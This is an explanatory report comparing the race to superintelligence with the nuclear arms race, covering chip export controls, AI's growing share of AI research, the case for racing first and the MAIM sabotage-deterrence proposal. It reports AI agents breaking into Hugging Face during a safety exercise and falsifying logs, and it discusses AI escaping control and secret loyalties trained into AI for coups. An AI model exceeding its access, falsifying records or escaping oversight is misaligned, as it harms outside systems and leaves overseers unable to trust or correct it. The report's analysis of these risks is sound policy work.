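# The race to superintelligence compared with the nuclear arms race, and whether careful developers can keep pace

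## The nuclear race and the AI race in outline

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built it, but a handful of companies in the United States and China are building systems that could lead to it, some of them with that aim. Politicians, executives and scholars often describe the competition between these companies as a new nuclear arms race. People who use the comparison draw opposite lessons from it, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because "the nuclear arms race" can mean two very different contests: the wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb or the decades of stockpiling that followed.

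### What the words mean

Most writers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the milestone before superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Definitions vary, and Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of papers for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Most of these definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of subjects and with some autonomy. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved quickly to earlier dates,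 and a few writers hold that AGI is already here.

"Superintelligence" has recently acquired a looser meaning. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September 2026 that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the term the same way in November, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes it as the administration's preferred term. This usage covers even an ordinary chatbot, so an official "dialogue on superintelligence" is about AI in general. The literature on the race still uses the word in its strong sense.

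Progress from AGI to superintelligence might be slow, or it might come through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI systems improve AI systems. AI that is good at engineering helps to produce AI that is better at it, and the cycle repeats. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop need not stop at software, since AI could also improve the design of chips and the capacity to manufacture them. Nobody has settled whether the loop would speed up or slow down, which depends on whether each gain in ability is large enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the next one. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change much.

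An intelligence explosion could make a small lead in the race much more important. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A six-month lead gives a developer somewhat better products if progress is steady, but if progress becomes explosive, it could separate a superintelligent system from a merely clever one. The leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether such an advantage is possible is among the most contested points in the debate.

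Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and cannot be corrected. Small failures of control have already happened. The US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, described how nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs. People discovered and investigated that incident, but a full loss of control could not be corrected later, which is why a race to superintelligence might have no human winner. International relations scholars describe states as living in anarchy, with no authority above them. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place instead.

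The rest of this report distinguishes between a technology race and an arms race. A technology race is a contest to reach a capability first, and it ends or changes character when someone does. The race to land people on the Moon, for example, ended in July 1969. In an arms race, rivals keep adding to their armaments in response to each other, with no fixed end. Britain and Germany built battleships against one another for years before 1914, and no single ship could have decided the contest. Writers on AI are often unclear about which kind of race they mean. The papers by Kreps and colleagues do not share a definition of a race, and the editors of the volume point to an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

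### The two nuclear races

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and within months physicists realized that fission might power a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs were possible and that Germany might be interested in them. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. The US Army took it on in 1942, and Britain and Canada contributed. The project employed more than 100,000 people and spent about two billion dollars, most of it on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The German effort stayed small. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had concluded from captured papers that Germany had no bomb in prospect, but the American work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first device in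 New Mexico on 16 July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

The people who ran the effort to build the first atomic bomb saw it as a technology race with a finishing line. The United States then held a monopoly for four years. During that time, the United Nations failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union continued its own programme, which drew on espionage. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Both sides now had the bomb, and they began to compete over how many weapons each had, how powerful the weapons were and how fast they could reach their targets.

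The American figures below are rounded year-end totals that the US government has declassified. The Soviet figures are estimates by Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who for many years tracked the world's arsenals for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Moscow has never published a comparable series.

| Date | Event | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 2 | 0 |
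| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 170 | 1 |
| November 1952 | The United States tests a thermonuclear (hydrogen) device | about 840 | about 50 |
| August 1957 | The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental ballistic missile | about 5,500 | about 650 |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | about 29,600 | over 9,000 |
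| 1986 | World stockpile at its peak | about 23,300 | about 40,000 |

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at a little over 31,000 warheads. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were both putting missiles into hardened silos and submarines, which gave each a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Britain had tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed this spread by recognising these five countries as nuclear-weapon states and committing its other parties not to acquire such weapons. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. The treaty set no ceiling on the superpowers' arsenals, and the Soviet one roughly quadrupled between 1968 and 1986. At the peak, the world held well over 60,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them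 American or Soviet.

When an American commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, it has in mind the situation of 1942, when a single concentrated effort could be carried to completion. People who discuss AI in terms of deterrence or arms control are drawing on the later period, when two armed rivals had to coexist.

### Who is competing in AI

Private companies are the main competitors in the AI race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives their ratings on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the four American leaders were Anthropic (1,503 points), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), followed by two Chinese companies, Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). Under the chess rating formula that Arena's scale is based on, the 54-point gap between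 Anthropic and Alibaba means that voters would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 58 per cent of the time. These votes are a poor guide to who could build superintelligence, but they do identify the main competitors. Meta is another on the American side, and Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, also names Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group on the Chinese side.

VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, expressed the common American view that the United States leads the AI race and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

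Governments owned the laboratories, factories and weapons in the nuclear race, whereas the US and Chinese governments influence AI mostly from outside, through what they permit, fund or forbid. In Washington the race is close to official doctrine, and Rendall and colleagues collect statements to that effect. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration has said it is determined to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Company leaders use similar language. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 about the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

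Beijing's aims are harder to read. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but this is an inference about intentions, which an intelligence service could get wrong in either direction. Chinese developers certainly want to stay near the front and to get the chips they need to do so. Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments have opened a dialogue on AI risk. In November 2026 their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

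### The contest over chips

Washington's strongest lever is hardware. Training and running a large model takes a lot of compute, meaning computing hardware and the processing it provides, and the American company Nvidia sells the chips that developers most want. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the repeated revisions that followed. A year after the first rules, officials tightened them to cover chips that designers such as Nvidia had engineered to fall just under the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending licensing to the whole world, but in May, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Late in 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a strong chip but not its best, under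 licences that the Commerce Department grants case by case. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

Beyond the licences, Chinese developers could gain access to American hardware by smuggling it or by legally renting time on Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre, most often in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology into China. On renting, Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that this remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. The institute expected the share to reach a third by the end of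 2027. The article also relays a claim by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. DePue made the claim in a post on X, so it deserves some caution.

On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia to see Xi, his administration moved against both routes. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence, except for American companies that run data centres there. Overseas data centres also need a licence if they supply large volumes of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms, and those that already do so have until February 2027 to obtain one or drop the customers. Chips that serve social media and some other commercial uses are exempt. China's foreign ministry called the move economic coercion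 and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said in a Mint story that even half-hearted enforcement would make the rule "a pretty big shift". As of December 2026, it is unclear how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce it.

Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Singh reports that a source at one leading Chinese laboratory said developers there also fear an American ban on these models.

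### How much AI research AI already does

An intelligence explosion would begin inside the AI companies, so the closest thing to an early indicator is how much AI research AI already does. Outsiders see little of this, but public tests give a partial view. One of them, CORE-Bench, asks a model to rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI systems went from about 20 per cent success on this test in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The report also acknowledges that such scores do not measure how much these gains speed up AI development.

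In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Lead" refers to AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. An AL5 system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution with no human involved. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal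 platform.

The 26 per cent figure is the company's assessment of itself, made with its own product and based on records that no outsider can examine. Staff sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people carried out those tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. The jump from under 1 per cent in six months is large enough that some rise is very likely real, but this method makes the exact level less certain.

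Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the safety documentation for a model released in the same month, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is compatible with the company's evidence that its AI does a fast-growing part of the work, including the 26 per cent figure. Suppose that figure is a share of working time, and that Claude did all of that work instantly while the rest went on as before. The whole would then take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Doubling the pace in this way would require eliminating half of the work. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also saves time on tasks where it only collaborates, or smaller, because the tasks it leads still need supervision and have to wait for experiments to run. Whether rivals are further along is unknown, since they do not publish the same measure.

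### Four views and what divides them

People have drawn four broad positions from the nuclear comparison. Some want a careful developer, meaning a firm or state that accepts delay or expense to lower the risk of disaster, to reach superintelligence first and use its lead to make the technology safe. Others want rivals to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, much as nuclear states threaten retaliation. Advocates of mutual restraint want competitors to hold back together under terms that each can check. Many critics would drop the comparison because they think it misdescribes AI or helps to create the race it is meant to describe. Which position looks sensible depends largely on whether being first would bring lasting dominance and whether careful developers can keep up as rivals multiply. It also depends on what would change if developers shared their research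 or if states could monitor each other's programmes.

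## The case for getting there first and spending the lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first full statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that it could then automate AI research, compressing a decade of progress into a year or less. He compared the resulting military advantage to the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition's technology was decades ahead. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence first, with time to spare. Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in his forecast coming true.

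The argument has five premises, which later writers have adapted:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, so abstaining only changes who does it.
2. The first to build it will set the terms for everyone else.
3. An authoritarian or careless winner would be worse than a careful, democratic one.
4. A developer with a lead can give up part of it to make the technology safe.
5. Rivals who know they are behind will accept a deal.

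This view differs from a plain call to race because it would use the lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner worried most about a close contest, in which a developer only two months ahead would have to press on or lose, even if it found its systems misbehaving. With a two-year lead, it could stop and fix them. Once an American victory was clear, he wanted the United States to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

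US policymakers have embraced racing more readily than caution. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, it specifically proposed that Congress fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Department give AI supplies its highest priority rating, DX. Neither measure concerned safety. The Trump administration claimed in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The plan proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, but no point at which developers should slow down.

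In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, now calls for companies to improve their models more slowly while the United States keeps its lead. He says he changed his mind about speed because AI has begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

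### The lesson of the Manhattan Project

The main lesson supporters of a crash programme take from the Manhattan Project is that a state can turn a scientific possibility into a working device before anyone else if it concentrates talent and money and works in secret. The wartime record supports this. Nobody knew which method of making bomb fuel would work, so the Army built plants for several at once and accepted that some might fail. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, obtained the top wartime priority rating for scarce materials, much as the commission wanted a DX rating for AI. Physicists, chemists and engineers worked together behind a fence at Los Alamos, and they tested a bomb less than three years after Groves took charge.

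The nuclear comparison proves less about winning a race. The Americans beat a small German effort, which is weak evidence about a contest with a strong and determined rival. American secrecy also failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. The Americans could also control the bomb once they had it, whereas the builders of a superintelligence might finish first and still lose control of it.

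Secrecy also limited democratic oversight. Most members of Congress voted money for the project without knowing what it was, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing about two weeks after he became president. A government that developed superintelligence with the same secrecy would weaken the oversight that is supposed to make a democratic winner safer than an authoritarian one. The Action Plan instead compares AI to the space race and encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download.

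### Inevitability and the winner's terms

In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and that authoritarian states must not do so first. Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant party.

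Saying that a pause is infeasible is different from saying that it is undesirable. If a pause is merely infeasible, the right response may be to make it feasible, for example by improving ways to check compliance. If it is undesirable even when everyone joins, the case for building superintelligence has to rest on its benefits and on confidence that people can build it safely. The belief that a race is inevitable also becomes partly self-fulfilling when the leading companies and governments act on it. Rendall and colleagues advise Washington not to provoke China into a race that China might otherwise avoid.

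Claims about what the winner gets range from military dominance, as Aschenbrenner claimed, to influence over technical standards. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that US military, economic and scientific leadership may depend on winning at the frontier of AI.

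Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that such statements don't specify what a country would lead in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and vehicles. AI-guided drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which a high benchmark score doesn't provide. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American defences could neither detect nor survive. Supporters can reply that superintelligence would improve factories and weapons too. That would require an intelligence explosion fast enough to overcome those physical limits, and even then rivals might catch up before the advantage became permanent.

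### Who would be a worse winner?

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He says projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would run risks that US companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who follows Chinese AI, compares Anthropic's certainty about such matters to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

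The claim about carefulness is the weaker of Amodei's two reasons. American companies' agents have already broken into outside systems, and Amodei tells every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own failure. Bauschard also points to a tension between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his treatment of China's AI as an obedient instrument of the state. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the nationality of its builders matters much less, so the preference for a democratic winner makes most sense if control succeeds.

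Those are also the cases in which the winner could become a dictator at home. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, and these people can refuse. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei worried about too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wanted an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for propaganda against a country's own people, and that he suggested new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two main risks.

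*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to an institution. Someone could also secretly build such loyalties in during training, and they could carry over into systems the army uses. Or a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. A single national project would make that last route easier because it would remove the competing developers whose systems might expose or resist a plot.

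Aschenbrenner answered that a government project would at least operate under courts, Congress and a chain of command, while a private company would give comparable power to its chief executive. That is a fair argument against leaving superintelligence to one company. But the institutions he trusted would have to supervise a secret programme moving faster than any they have handled, and they depend on human officials whom the technology could replace. Supporters of a national project therefore need to explain who could stop its director, and how, before they can claim that a democracy winning the race would be the safer outcome.

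### Spending the lead, or using it to go faster

Extra time improves safety only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their alignment (how well an AI system's aims match its developers' intentions) was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes "an extra year or two" before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would use the time to improve their training methods, test models for longer and learn more about what happens inside them.

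However, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about six to seven months, which is too short for a slowdown of a year or two. Amodei wants to widen the lead first, with tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against theft. The ChinaTalk analysis also suggests that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than it seems, because Chinese developers save time by following American work and would have less to follow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. Whether these advantages would be enough for careful developers to keep pace is an open question.

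A developer with a lead may also never use it for safety. It may use the lead to pull further ahead instead, and competition gives it reasons to do so. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes this pressure in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported external testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage allows that some of the change reflects better procedures, but he also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right to relax safeguards if competitors did.

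The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for a developer stopping when it is ahead. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no serious bomb programme, and work sped up for the rest. The project's scientists did take one catastrophic risk seriously. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others used physics they already understood to calculate that it almost certainly would not. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so the leading developer would have to decide when the evidence of safety was good enough while rivals were catching up.

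Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and thinks it should not set its own speed. Amodei partly agrees, and proposes laws that would require independent audits and set speed limits. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who check its conduct from within. Mowshowitz welcomes this but reports that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

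Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or why it would notice in time if it could not. Amodei has said that the company would stop if that happened. That promise needs a test that developers can fail, and someone other than the developer to judge the result. Without those, the plan depends on the winner being careful, and winning doesn't make that more likely, since a developer that skips safety work has more time and money for getting ahead.

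### Rivals who steal or attack

Rivals can also shrink a lead by copying the leader's work. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work, and that thieves may then use it more recklessly. Rivals can also copy without breaking in. The Decoder's account of Anthropic's 2028 paper describes Chinese laboratories using thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers. They can then train their own models on those answers, a method known as distillation. The ChinaTalk analysis estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work by these and other means, which together cut the potential US lead roughly in half.

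Aschenbrenner recognised this weakness and devoted one of his essays to it. He wanted AI companies to protect model parameters and research methods like military secrets. Better security would help, but the Soviet penetration of Los Alamos suggests that it has limits. Guards and fences did not stop a trusted insider there, and today's AI companies have far more connections with the outside world than the wartime laboratory did.

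Other rivals might prefer to attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, strike American interests or disrupt the AI programme itself before the advantage became durable. This incentive grows as the promise of dominance becomes more convincing. Aschenbrenner hoped a generous offer would dissuade China from a last attempt at sabotage, but he would have made it only once an American victory was clear, when China would also have the least time left to act.

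### Bargaining from strength

Supporters expect a clear lead to make agreement easier. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues on Noahpinion that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei hopes to widen the lead over three to five years so that limits can be negotiated. Talks would begin with narrow matters, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. They might eventually produce a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors. This timetable is hard to reconcile with his fear that an AI swarm could seize much of the internet within a year.

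Nuclear history gives little support to the idea that a country in the lead can get its rival to accept limits. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The two countries first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. American strength may still have helped persuade Moscow to negotiate, but the Soviet Union wanted to close the gap before it accepted limits.

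China has reason to see a similar trap in AI. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 letter in *The Straits Times*, argues that a government is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat.

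The offer to China matters as much as the language. Aschenbrenner proposed guaranteeing China that a victorious America would leave its government alone. Amodei's January essay, as The Decoder reports, supports using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader who read both would have good reason to doubt the guarantee. The two governments have nonetheless set up a channel for reporting AI incidents while the United States is ahead and its chip controls are in force. This suggests that pressure does not rule out modest cooperation, although neither side has agreed to slow AI development.

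### Speed without secrecy

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, offers a different reason to move quickly in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. This uncertainty feeds a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Between 1945 and 1962, she writes, deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those over Berlin and Cuba. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for such mistakes.

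Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand one another. Officials could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy. If several states used similar assumptions and formats, their forecasts might converge. She wants governments and companies to build separate systems, rather than one world system under the United Nations, and to share methods for testing them without giving up control or publishing their secrets.

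This argument favors speed but gives little support to a Manhattan Project for AI. Kreps wants AGI to be shared infrastructure instead of "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". Her case depends on governments and companies being open enough to follow one another's progress through published tests and signs of computing use. She concedes that an open state could lose ground to a secretive one, and that AI systems that occasionally make errors could mislead leaders who trust them too much. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure may reduce transparency.

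Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a faster programme could shorten the period of uncertainty by many years. Brundage, writing in the same volume in 2025, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable that period is already short, and going faster would mostly take time away from safety testing.

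## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack before it ends. Some strategists hope to use this danger to create stability, much as fear of retaliation helped keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their proposal is named after nuclear deterrence but works differently.

### How nuclear deterrence came to work

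In the early 1950s, American nuclear weapons depended mostly on bombers at a limited number of air bases. Albert Wohlstetter and other analysts at the RAND Corporation warned that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground. Weapons that an enemy can destroy in one blow endanger both sides, because each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Submarines and hardened silos removed much of that incentive in the 1960s by giving the superpowers a second-strike capability. Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, wanted the forces that survived a Soviet attack to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Once the Soviet Union could do similar damage, neither country could expect to gain from starting a nuclear war. The strategist Donald Brennan, who disliked this arrangement, popularized the name "mutual assured destruction"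 because its abbreviation is MAD.

Missile defences threatened to upset the arrangement. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike, so a country that built one could appear to be planning to strike first. Its rival would probably respond by building more missiles. When McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack immoral. The Soviet Union nonetheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the United States in 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Until the United States withdrew in 2002, the treaty required both countries to leave most of their people undefended, while submarines and silos protected their weapons.

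### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar standoff over AI, in which any state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they recommend that governments keep it that way. Their strategy also includes keeping chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and strengthening AI and chip-making at home.

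A state that is behind has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls it, the rival could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, perhaps including some that would disarm a nuclear power. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. Promises of restraint offer little reassurance because nothing would force the winner to keep them. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of this debate, considers whether the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any successor AI without that safeguard. Delaney thinks the United States might be reluctant to constrain itself that much.

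States would respond to a threatening project in steps, starting with espionage and covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical attacks on data centres. As a last step, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the saboteur find out whether those measures are enough.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect this standoff to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. This resembles the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, under which each side accepted some vulnerability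 to reassure the other.

That exposure conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to guard AI companies' work like military secrets. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor their work and don't need to resort to missiles. But a company that foreign spies can get into may also be open to criminals, and keeping powerful models away from criminals is part of the same strategy.

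Michael Mazarr objects in his RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. MAD worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would make first strikes standing policy. Data centres are more like the bombers of the early 1950s than the cities of 1972, because destroying them removes the power that the attacker fears.

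Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. MAIM would need to last only some years, until governments have more reliable ways to check on each other. If they are right, the history of attacks on nuclear programmes is a better guide to MAIM than the history of MAD.

### A line that everyone can see

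A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and early-warning systems can usually detect it in time for a response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney count this clarity among seven conditions that made MAD work. AI development has no equivalent event. A developer can make progress in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely without people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation on its own. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest how a company might approach this line. Its models led a fast-growing share of its AI research, but none of the work was fully autonomous. A rival government with access to those figures would have found no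 obvious moment to act.

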